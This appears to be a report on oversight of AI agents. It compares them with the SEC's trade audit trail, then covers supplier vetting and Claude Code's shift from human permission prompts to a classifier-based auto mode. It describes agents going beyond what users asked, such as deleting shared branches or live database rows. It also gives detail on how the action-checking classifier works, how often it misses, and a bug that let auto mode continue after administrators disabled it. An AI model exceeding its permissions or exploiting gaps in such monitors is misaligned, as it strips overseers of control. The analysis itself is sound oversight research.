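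Brokers and exchanges both report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). If a broker claims to have sent an order at 10:15:02, the exchange that received it should have a matching entry. This makes the record harder to falsify than the manufacturer's log of its recruitment agent, because no outsider keeps a separate record of what that agent did.

The CAT has cost far more than expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. On those figures, the cost per million records was about $1.61, below the expected $3.82, so the total rose because of the higher volume.

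Exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding plan, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. An interim plan splits the CAT fee for each trade equally between the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, but brokers can't be billed after March 2028.

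### What the cuts removed

The SEC has also reduced what the CAT contains. In February 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of American investors, and in January 2026 it made this permanent and allowed the deletion of data already collected. SEC chairman Atkins (2026) told a Senate committee that the exchanges expected these changes to save $7–9 million a year. Privacy was another motive. The American Securities Association, an industry group, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's orders across different brokers, but they have to ask the brokers who the customer is.

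Larger savings followed in March 2026, when the SEC let the operators delete data older than three years, relaxed their processing deadlines and approved a spending cap, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) adds that the changes limit functions that regulators seldom use. The SEC says the total saving is up to $94.1 million compared with the 2025 budget, according to MLex's *US SEC says it cut up to $94.1 million* (2026). The budget for 2026 is about $156 million, still almost three times the original estimate.

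With a three-year retention period, the linked record of the orders may be gone by the time a regulator learns in 2030 of manipulation in 2026. That period is still six times the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

In April 2026 the SEC asked whether it should replace the CAT with a different audit trail. In November it proposed to take over the system and fund it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC. They would have to keep most order time-stamping clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, while clocks used only for manual orders could be off by a second, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

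Many of the companies that pay for the CAT supported public funding, including the trading firm Citadel and the exchange operators Nasdaq and Cboe. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, argues for it in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, which blames the current funding and governance for the cost overruns. These companies mostly object to the cost and to having little control over it. The duty to report orders has survived each round of cuts, but the records are less detailed and are stored for less time. Under the proposal, Congress could also make the reports less useful by leaving the duty in place but providing too little money to process the data.

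Cost should threaten an AI agent's log much less. The manufacturer's invoice agent takes 2,000 actions a day, or 730,000 a year. At the CAT's rate of $1.61 per million records, storing and processing records of them would cost just over a dollar a year. The real cost would be higher, because an agent's log may include long prompts and documents, and the CAT's budget leaves out what brokers spend on reporting. But attentive review of the same actions costs $1,000 a day in the earlier example, so a company trying to save money would cut review first.

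### How far AI agents resemble trading software

Breeden doubts that a person can approve every action an agent takes. In share trading, people stopped approving every order years ago. The order limits and records that replaced their approval worked partly because orders are much more uniform than office tasks. An order consists mainly of a share, whether to buy or sell it, a quantity and a price, and a broker can express most of what could go wrong as a number.

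| Action | Numerical limits that could stop a bad one | Chance of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a share order | Price, size, total exposure, number of repeats | An exchange may cancel an obvious error, and the firm can trade out of the position |
| Paying an invoice | Amount, daily total, duplicate invoice numbers | The bank may recover the money if someone reacts quickly |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Number of changes a day, which would miss a single fraud | Easy until the next payment |
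| Rejecting a job applicant | Number of rejections a day, which would miss an unfair one | Possible until someone else has the job |

Payments are the most similar to share orders, and a company could supervise them in much the same way. A change of bank details has no amount for software to check against a limit, which is a good reason to keep the phone call to the supplier. A limit on rejections can restrict how many applicants a runaway agent turns away, but it won't reveal when the agent has scored a qualified applicant too low.

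Trades also cannot always be undone. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six of the 154 stocks affected, those with the most extreme price moves. Knight had to close its positions in the rest through further trades, and lost the $460 million doing so.

Knight bore most of that loss, although other investors also traded at distorted prices. A broker therefore has a strong financial reason to set limits even if no inspector checks them. When an employer's agent rejects good applicants or an insurer's software denies valid claims, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Those companies have less reason to build effective limits voluntarily once human approval ends.

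Most offices also face less competitive pressure to drop human approval than electronic dealers do. A dealer can lose money by being a thousandth of a second late, while a manufacturer that takes a day to approve an invoice due in 30 days usually loses nothing from the delay. The manufacturer still has to pay the reviewer, and a customer-service or coding agent that stops to ask for approval keeps someone waiting. But a company that wants a person to check new suppliers or large payments can accept the delay.

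## Supplier vetting: questionnaires, SOC 2 reports and contract terms

A company that wants a person to check its agent's payments before they go out has to buy an agent that can pause for that check. Large companies handle this through supplier vetting. They send the supplier a questionnaire, ask for an outside auditor's report or certificate, negotiate the contract, and review the supplier again at renewal. Vetting leads suppliers to spend heavily on proof of good security, and some buyers now include questions about agents. But vetting seldom shows whether a control works, partly because the supplier chooses and pays the auditor.

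### From questionnaire to renewal

If the manufacturer buys its invoice agent from a young software company, the manufacturer's security staff will probably start with a standard questionnaire. A common one is the SIG, published by Shared Assessments, a consortium that major banks and audit firms formed in 2005, according to Rescana's *SIG Questionnaire*. A supplier can give the same answers to many customers. Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook Updates* reports that thousands of organisations use the SIG and announces new material on AI governance.

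In June, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released a new version of its questionnaire for AI suppliers, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). It contains 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). A supplier that spent five minutes on each question would need almost 27 hours to complete it.

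The answers are only the supplier's own statements, so the manufacturer also asks for an independent report, usually a SOC 2. It can then turn the most important answers into contract terms. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes a private standard for AI agents, lists useful terms in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board. They include the right to audit the supplier, notice of changes, and arrangements for leaving the supplier. The manufacturer might require 30 days' notice before the supplier replaces the language model, and the right to export the full log every month. The export right would protect later audits if the supplier, like Microsoft, kept prompts for only 20 days.

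A contract gives the buyer a remedy if the supplier breaks a promise, but the buyer still has to notice the breach, and changes to an agent are easy to miss. AIUC suggests reassessing an agent when its model, instructions, tools, permissions or approval thresholds change, and a supplier can alter several of these in a routine update.

Customers also receive some agents without vetting them, because suppliers add AI features to software already in use. The agenda for a privacy conference in October listed a session, IAPP's *When Your Vendors Start Thinking* (2026), on risks that appear this way after a supplier has passed its first review. If the manufacturer bought its accounting software in 2023 and the supplier switched on an agent in 2026, the renewal may be the first time anyone asks what the agent can do.

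### What buyers ask about agents

Published questionnaires already contain detailed questions about approval. Reco, which sells security software, pairs each question in its *AI Vendor Security Questionnaire* with an answer that should worry the buyer. ProcessUnity, which runs supplier assessments, added an AI section in March 2026 with questions about data retention and whether the supplier logs every version of its model. The table's warnings on autonomous actions, approval settings and stopping the agent come from Reco. The other warnings, and the tests in the last column, are suggestions for a buyer such as the manufacturer.

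| Question for the supplier | Worrying answer | How the buyer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions can the agent take without approval? | The supplier cannot list them | Compare the list with what the agent's account is able to do |
| Can we require approval for each type of action? | There is one setting for everything | Require approval for payments only, then give the agent a test invoice |
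| Who can switch approval off? | Any user | Try it from an ordinary clerk's account |
| What does the log contain? | Only the final result | Reconstruct a test payment from the log alone |
| How long do you keep the logs? | For less time than our auditor needs | Ask for an entry from the start of the stated period |
| Who can stop the agent? | Only the supplier, or nobody | Press stop halfway through a task |

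Most of these tests take minutes in a trial account, and they give the manufacturer better evidence than a supplier's written "yes". But they cover only what the software can do. The manufacturer also needs to know what share of bad payments its approvers will catch, but the supplier can't tell it that because the approvers are the manufacturer's own staff.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on how a service company protects the systems and data it handles for its customers. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, these reports date to 2011, and certified public accountants perform the examinations under standards set by the AICPA, their American professional body. The report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but need not cover all five. A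 report limited to security would describe how the supplier keeps intruders out, but would give the manufacturer much less information about whether the supplier's software processes invoices accurately.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

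A supplier might require a second engineer to approve every change to its agent's code. For a Type I report, the auditor might read the rule and check on 30 June that the software enforces it. For a Type II report covering January to June, the auditor might pick 25 of the 400 changes made in that period and look for the second engineer's approval on each. This is a much better test, but a sample can still miss many unapproved changes. If 20 of the 400 changes had gone in without approval, there would be about a 27% chance that the sample included none of them.

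The auditor in this example would establish that a colleague approved each change, but not that the colleague read the code. Auditors of company accounts have the same difficulty with managers' signatures. *Journal of Accountancy* adds that a rushed SOC 2 examiner may take the supplier's word where the standards call for a more thorough procedure.

A larger limitation for human approval is that a SOC 2 report covers the supplier, while the clerk who approves the agent's payments works for the manufacturer. A good report could assure the manufacturer that the supplier's engineers can't secretly turn off its approval step or edit its log, but it could not show that the clerk spends two seconds on each request.

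### Who chooses the auditor

The supplier chooses and pays its SOC 2 auditor. Public companies pay their auditors too, but PCAOB inspectors examine samples of that work. Other accountants check SOC 2 work through the AICPA's peer review system.

Many suppliers now find their auditor through a company that sells software for collecting audit evidence. The software can save suppliers and auditors a lot of work by pulling records directly from the supplier's systems, so staff don't have to take dozens of screenshots. But some of these companies promise a report within weeks or even hours, and refer their customers to accounting firms in their own networks. An accountant quoted in *Journal of Accountancy* said that any five reports from some high-volume firms would be the same except for the client's logo.

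The AICPA's ethics staff have described how arrangements with tool sellers can compromise an auditor. According to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an auditor may depend on one seller for most of its clients, or may have agreed to finish by a deadline the seller set. Some sellers offer a package that includes the examination and set the auditor's fee. An auditor in that position has a reason to avoid reporting failed controls, because both the seller and the company being examined want a favorable report.

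### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

SOC 2 predates AI agents, and buyers have started to ask for evidence more specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that an outside body has audited the supplier's system of policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, but not that a particular agent stops for human approval before paying an invoice.

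AIUC-1, AIUC's standard, applies to specific agent products. It has 51 requirements, according to *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. Accredited outside auditors assess the supplier's controls, while AIUC runs its own technical tests and issues the certificate. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the evaluation of the automation company UiPath covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios and that the tests must be repeated every quarter.

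| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What the manufacturer would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the supplier's chosen controls worked over a period | Whether those controls cover the agent at all |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the supplier manages its AI | How this agent behaves |
| AIUC-1 | The agent's safeguards and its behaviour under attack | Whether its own settings and reviewers are adequate |

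AIUC-1 emphasises records more than human approval. In AIUC's example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund, the expected evidence includes restrictions on which tools the agent can use, transaction limits, and a record of each tool call. Human approval of sensitive actions is added only if the supplier or assessor has selected it as a "supplemental" control. A supplier could apparently earn the certificate for an agent that issues refunds within set limits without human approval.

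AIUC prefers logs that include inputs, outputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals, overrides and results, which overlaps with the list that accountants drew up under COSO's guidance. It advises against relying on the model's own account of its reasoning. It also wants companies to test whether staff can pause an agent, which would give the manufacturer more assurance than a picture showing that a stop button exists.

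AIUC acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance. It also says that a supplier's certificate does not prove that a customer has set the agent up safely, which is correct but is also an argument for buying more assessments. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* describes the company as a founding technical contributor to the standard, and ElevenLabs is also a contributor, so some suppliers helped write the standard they were then certified against. Their expertise probably made the standard more practical, but contributing also gives them a say in which controls stay optional.

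Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the alliance is preparing an annex to its assurance programme that will cover catastrophic risks, including loss of human oversight.

### Whether the requirements move purchases

The most direct evidence on purchases of agent controls comes from Okta, a login and access management software company that sells such controls. In January 2026, it had the research company AlphaSights survey 150 IT and security decision-makers. Okta's *Survey* (2026) reports that 86% considered AI agent workflows very important or mission-critical, 69% said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents, and 49% considered audit trails critical before an agent goes into production.

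Okta also asked respondents how controls on agents would affect whether they renewed the applications they spent most on. For 17%, the controls would be a significant requirement, while 59% expected them to have a strong positive influence on the decision and 22% a moderate one. Okta combines these groups to report that 98% will take agent controls into account "to some degree".

The 17% is the more informative number because only this group described the controls as a requirement. The rest said they would favor a product that had them, which is easy to say and still lets them choose a cheaper product without them. The 17% comes to about 26 people, and even if the 150 had been a random sample of buyers, the true share could easily be anywhere from 11% to 23%. All of the answers concern future renewals, so they don't show which contracts these people later canceled or signed.

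Okta used the survey to promote Cross App Access, a protocol for connecting agents to business applications. The renewal figures are harder to interpret because Okta describes them in one place as covering agent controls in general and in another as covering its protocol. The protocol lets a company approve an agent's access to an application, limit it and later revoke it. An administrator at the manufacturer would approve the invoice agent's connection to the accounting system once, and the agent could then work without further approval. So a buyer could insist on everything Okta recommends without requiring a person to approve each payment.

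Other figures suggest that companies are going ahead with weak controls. Only 27% of Okta's respondents agreed that their identity systems were fully equipped to govern agents and other non-human users at scale, although most considered agents very important to their plans. State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* cites a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations by Ethisphere, which advises companies on ethics, and two partners. Only 15% had put AI clauses in their supplier code of conduct, and only 14% had audited at least half of their suppliers. Companies can set AI terms in other documents, so the 15% may understate how many do so. Still, the share that had acted is far below the 98% who told Okta what they would do.

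For SOC 2, by contrast, there is good reason to believe that suppliers without a report lose sales. *Journal of Accountancy* says that many suppliers seek one because a contract with a business partner requires it. Suppliers also spend heavily on software that helps them get one. Sacra's investment research note *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts Vanta's annual recurring revenue at about $220 million when it raised money in 2025, and its competitor Drata's at $98 million that January. This spending makes the sellers' advertising more believable. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*, describes how one seller, Scytale, toured New York's Tech Week in June with a truck and billboards telling start-ups that a prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have.

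This spending is evidence only about security reports. A buyer can see at once that a supplier has no SOC 2 report, but an approval step is harder to use as an entry requirement because almost any supplier of agents can say that approval is available and configurable. That answer meets the buyer's requirement even if the buyer never turns the setting on. A convincing test would compare bids that differed only in their approval controls.

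### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of helping customers obtain SOC 2 reports without real audits. The writer alleged that Delve produced fake evidence and drafted conclusions that accounting firms simply signed (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve, which had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, denies this. The allegations were still unproven in May, as Chio (2026) emphasised in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Chio runs a company that sells tools for checking suppliers.

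The published evidence came largely from a leaked spreadsheet of hundreds of customers' audit reports. The security research firm IANS reports in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical standard text with the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports gave the auditor's conclusion in the same words, including a sentence with a word missing. The whistleblower also alleged that conclusions were written before the observation periods had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective although evidence on logging and access reviews was missing.

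Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company does not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and give the final opinion. Customers can use their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve attributes the similar wording to standard frameworks and templates the auditors supplied, and says its pre-written policies and board minutes were starting points for customers to edit.

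Delve's chief executive later apologised to customers for the inconvenience and conceded that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free re-audits and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. He also called the posts a smear campaign by an attacker who had bought the product under false pretences and stolen data. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers said they were moving to competitors.

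Shared wording fits Delve's explanation fairly well, because audit opinions follow set forms and a mistake in a template will turn up in every copy. It doesn't prove that nobody tested the controls. A conclusion about January to June written in April would be much harder to explain, if the dates are right. By Delve's own account, customers received a draft report to edit before the auditors tested the controls. That is an odd order for work whose value depends on the auditor's independent conclusion, though it doesn't prove fraud either.

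Hundreds of suppliers gave these reports to customers, including large technology companies, yet the repeated mistakes became widely known only through a leak. Even if the audits were sound, buyers could not have told them from unsound ones by reading the reports. Many buyers probably just filed them, much as judges in Florida and Maine once accepted affidavits with a signature and a stamp.

Questionnaires can be handled the same way. Defending Delve, Kaushik noted that the anonymous critic had conceded that Delve's AI automated 70% of a security questionnaire. The automated answers may be accurate, but a buyer who sends 320 questions hoping to make a supplier think about its controls may get answers that software wrote.

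The AICPA has since asked its peer reviewers to look more closely at firms that issue many SOC 2 reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that checking one file is often not enough, and that reviewers who see warning signs may compare about five from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests would count against the firm, because each examination is supposed to respond to the client's own risks. The check is sensible and takes little work, but it is aimed at audit firms, and the supplier's customers may hear of a bad result long after they have relied on the report.

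### Large buyers and small ones

Large buyers can get much more out of vetting. A bank with 400 software suppliers may hold a dozen reports from the same audit firm and can compare them, while a small company sees only one. The bank can also insist on audit rights or a demonstration, and reject a poor report. Banks helped to create the SIG. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, written by a member of the consortium behind the AIUC-1 standard, lists JP Morgan as another member, along with sellers such as Salesforce and Oracle.

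A supplier has more reason to pay for a careful audit when the contract is larger. In a hypothetical example, a careful SOC 2 examination costs $40,000 and a quick one costs $10,000. If the supplier would earn $100,000 from a customer, the careful examination is worth the extra $30,000 only if it lowers the chance of losing the sale by at least 30 percentage points. For a bank's contract worth $1 million, 3 points are enough. A supplier that sells only to small companies, which rarely reject a report, has little commercial reason to pay for the careful examination.

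Small buyers benefit from what large ones demand. Once a supplier has paid for a careful examination to win a bank's business, it can give the same report and its completed questionnaire to a small manufacturer at almost no extra cost. Small buyers also get many product features this way. Microsoft's invoice agent runs in Business Central, which Microsoft sells mainly to small and medium-sized companies. A customer with three people in its accounts department gets the agent's block on new suppliers without negotiating for it.

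Controls that need more administration are less certain to spread. Software companies often reserve detailed audit logs and central settings for their enterprise plans, since large organisations need them and will pay more. An agent supplier might include a simple approve button in every plan but charge extra for approval rules based on amount, long log retention, or a setting that stops ordinary users from switching approval off. Defaults can also differ by type of customer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a separate default for enterprise customers.

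A small company that paid for all of this might still not be able to use it well, because second-person approval requires another employee with time to check, and reading a SOC 2 report properly requires knowing what should be in it. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises readers to evaluate the scope, testing and findings before relying on the conclusion. A company with one IT employee would probably do better to spend half an hour trying a test invoice in a trial account.

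## Coding agents: permission prompts in Claude Code

At the start of 2026, Claude Code in a trial account asked for permission before changing a file or running a command. By October, new sessions normally went ahead without asking, and a second AI model checked the riskier actions. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, first offered this as an option and later made it the default, including for enterprise customers. It had strong evidence that people barely reviewed the requests. In its largest test, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. The companies that have described their practice kept human review mainly for finished work and a few sensitive actions.

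### The original prompt and its replacement

Claude Code writes and tests software for a programmer who describes the task. It edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. Some commands can do harm, such as deleting a folder or sending a password to a stranger, so Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

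Suppose a programmer at the manufacturer asks the agent to fix a fault in the company's online order form. The agent changes four files, installs a library and runs the tests six times, so she gets 11 approval requests for one small repair. She can't leave the agent to work alone, because it will stop at the first request. To avoid this, users could write rules that let certain commands run without asking, or turn off the prompts with a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

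On 24 March Anthropic released a preview of an alternative, auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those in its project without further checks, because programmers keep earlier versions and can undo the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier first makes a quick, deliberately cautious decision, and reasons at length only if that decision is to block the action.

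The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could have hidden instructions in them.

Anthropic gives the example of a user asking the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). If the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, the classifier should block it, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user, much as Kaptein and colleagues proposed.

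In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It also missed nine of 52 real actions (17%) in which the agent had gone beyond what the employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission.

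Some of the 52 actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so human approval had worked in those cases. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approved every action carefully. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models the agent could use at the time, so the classifier and the agent could make the same mistake.

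### From preview to default

At first, a team could use auto mode only if an administrator allowed it, as Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Within about six months, administrators who didn't want auto mode had to opt out.

| Date in 2026 | Who got auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Team customers, as a preview |
| 10 July | All Claude Code users, as an option |
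| 14 August | Individual and Team plans, as the default |
| 28 September | Every plan, including Enterprise, as the default in the terminal and the VS Code editor |
| Late October | Individual and Team plans, as the default in most Claude apps |

In August Anthropic left Enterprise customers on the old default so that their administrators could review the change. It did the same for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It planned to switch both groups within about a month, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

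On 28 September, terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan began starting in auto mode unless someone had configured another mode, according to Anthropic's release notes for that day. Claude Code's separate default for enterprise customers therefore lasted just over six weeks after the August change. The October change to the other Claude apps excluded enterprise customers, and Anthropic said it would email their administrators before switching them.

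Companies that had already set their own default kept it, and the rest got auto mode. Anthropic's announcements don't include the number of companies in each group. Those numbers would be good evidence of how much corporate buyers want approval steps, because a company can keep the prompts with only one setting.

Claude Code still has the old approval step, which Anthropic renamed from "default" to "Manual" in July. A buyer whose supplier questionnaire covered only whether the agent supports human approval would have received the answer "yes" in both January and December.

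Anthropic also had to decide what the agent should do when nobody answers. An update on 1 July made Claude Code continue by itself if a user left a question unanswered for 60 seconds (Alders, *Claude Code*, 2026). Another release that month turned this off unless the user chose it. The questions were about what the user wanted and were separate from permission prompts, but a user who stepped away could still return to find work based on a choice they hadn't made. In September, Anthropic took the opposite approach to prompts about dangerous deletions in auto mode, so the agent doesn't run the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

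### How many dangerous commands people caught

In August Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval before starting work.

Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The 39% is also hard to interpret, because a user may reject a safe plan just to get a different design. Still, the contrast suggests that people think more about a plan, where they have a real choice to make, than about the eleventh request in a small repair.

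In an experiment that provides better evidence, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

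The published totals also show how far the two kinds of review overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Keeping these testers as a second check behind auto mode's classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers refused only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, well below their overall refusal rate.

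Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

With a catch rate of 13.6%, human review of the manufacturer's invoice agent would prevent about $54 of the $400 in expected daily harm. A check that caught 89% would prevent $356. But a classifier might do much worse on invoices than on commands, because a payment to a fraudster's account can look like any other payment, while a command that deletes a database looks dangerous in itself.

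Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran this comparison itself, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and these commands were clearly dangerous. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers, if only the fastest testers reached 50 prompts.

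Even so, these problems don't easily explain so large a gap. If working programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still catch only 41%. The study is weaker evidence about a trained reviewer who gets a few important requests a day and has time to read them.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

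These percentages don't show how often each mode causes harm, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

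### How developers say they oversee agents

Professional programmers seem to do most of their oversight before the agent starts and after it finishes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft, draws on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before auto mode existed.

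The developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. Many then worked out a plan with the agent and divided the job into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked closely at its reasoning. They talked most about reviewing the finished code, which they found difficult because there was so much of it and they had not written it. If they asked the agent to correct something, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

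They therefore took shortcuts. Some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed the tests. Others skimmed the code and the agent's summary. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

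A passing test is useful evidence only if it covers the relevant fault. If the manufacturer's agent misunderstands how the order form should calculate a discount and writes both the code and the test, the test may contain the same mistake and pass. This is another case of Bromley and Powell's means-ends gap.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which needed less watching. The interviews record what the developers said they did and can't show how many faults they caught. But the interviews fit Anthropic's figures well, since both suggest that people think more about plans than about individual actions.

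### The pull towards fewer prompts

Many users had removed the prompts themselves before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Among all users, 62% had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written their own rule allowing certain commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

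Auto mode therefore removes a human decision for users who were reading the prompts, but adds a check for users who had turned them off. While it is on, it also suspends very broad permission rules, so the classifier can examine commands that the user had exempted from review.

The change appeals to employers because it saves time. Anthropic says that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer proposes for colleagues to review. Auto mode may not have caused the whole increase, because the keenest users may have adopted it first. Some of the extra pull requests may also be work that nobody needed. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a separate study in which organisations using the coding tool Cursor's agent merged 26% more changes, but that study compares having the agent with not having it, so it provides little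 evidence about the effect of prompts.

Anthropic benefits too, since its models can do more work when they stop less often. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also no longer charges individual and Team customers for running the classifier in Claude Code, which removes one reason to keep manual prompts. Since 26 August, the prompt for a shell command has included the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a tired user can end most prompts with one keystroke.

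OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. If Anthropic had required a person to approve every command, programmers who disliked the interruptions could have moved to Codex or, more easily, turned the prompts off. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of competitive pressure, although here Anthropic replaced the human decision with another safeguard.

### What companies kept

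Administrators can still require human approval throughout their organisation. They can set manual approval as the default or disable auto mode. They can also ban particular commands, and a ban applies in every mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. If a company sets a tool to "ask", the agent normally has to ask a person before using it, even in the mode that skips other permission checks.

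Until a fix in August, a session already in auto mode stayed in it even if an administrator disabled the mode, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*. An agent working overnight could have kept taking unapproved actions for hours after the company using it had forbidden them.

Companies can also keep fuller logs. In June, Anthropic began to include the reason for each blocked action in the session's transcript and added a log entry with the model's replies. Claude Code can send such entries to a company's own log system, so the company doesn't have to rely on the supplier to store them. But the text of the replies stays hidden unless the company chooses to record it or was already recording users' prompts. A company that leaves the settings alone may later find that its log includes the agent's actions but not what the agent told the programmer.

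Vorwerck describes how three companies use auto mode. All three let the agent do routine work without asking, but each reserved some actions for people.

| Company | What auto mode does | What people or fixed rules still control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuro, self-driving technology | Runs experiments overnight and proposes code changes | An engineer checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out, and engineers ban the most dangerous commands |
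| Gusto, business software | Works across several code projects and compiles daily notes | A cloud engineer checks each action on live systems |
| Garner Health, healthcare technology | Researches and writes code in a standard process | A manager blocks automatic approval of messages to other people |

Nuro's engineers disliked the prompts, but the company thought letting them skip permissions entirely was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Before auto mode came out, Nuro engineer Kai Zhou built a prototype in which a small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He dropped it once Anthropic offered auto mode. Nuro's legal and security concerns therefore sustained demand for checks on the agent's actions, but not for human approval of each one.

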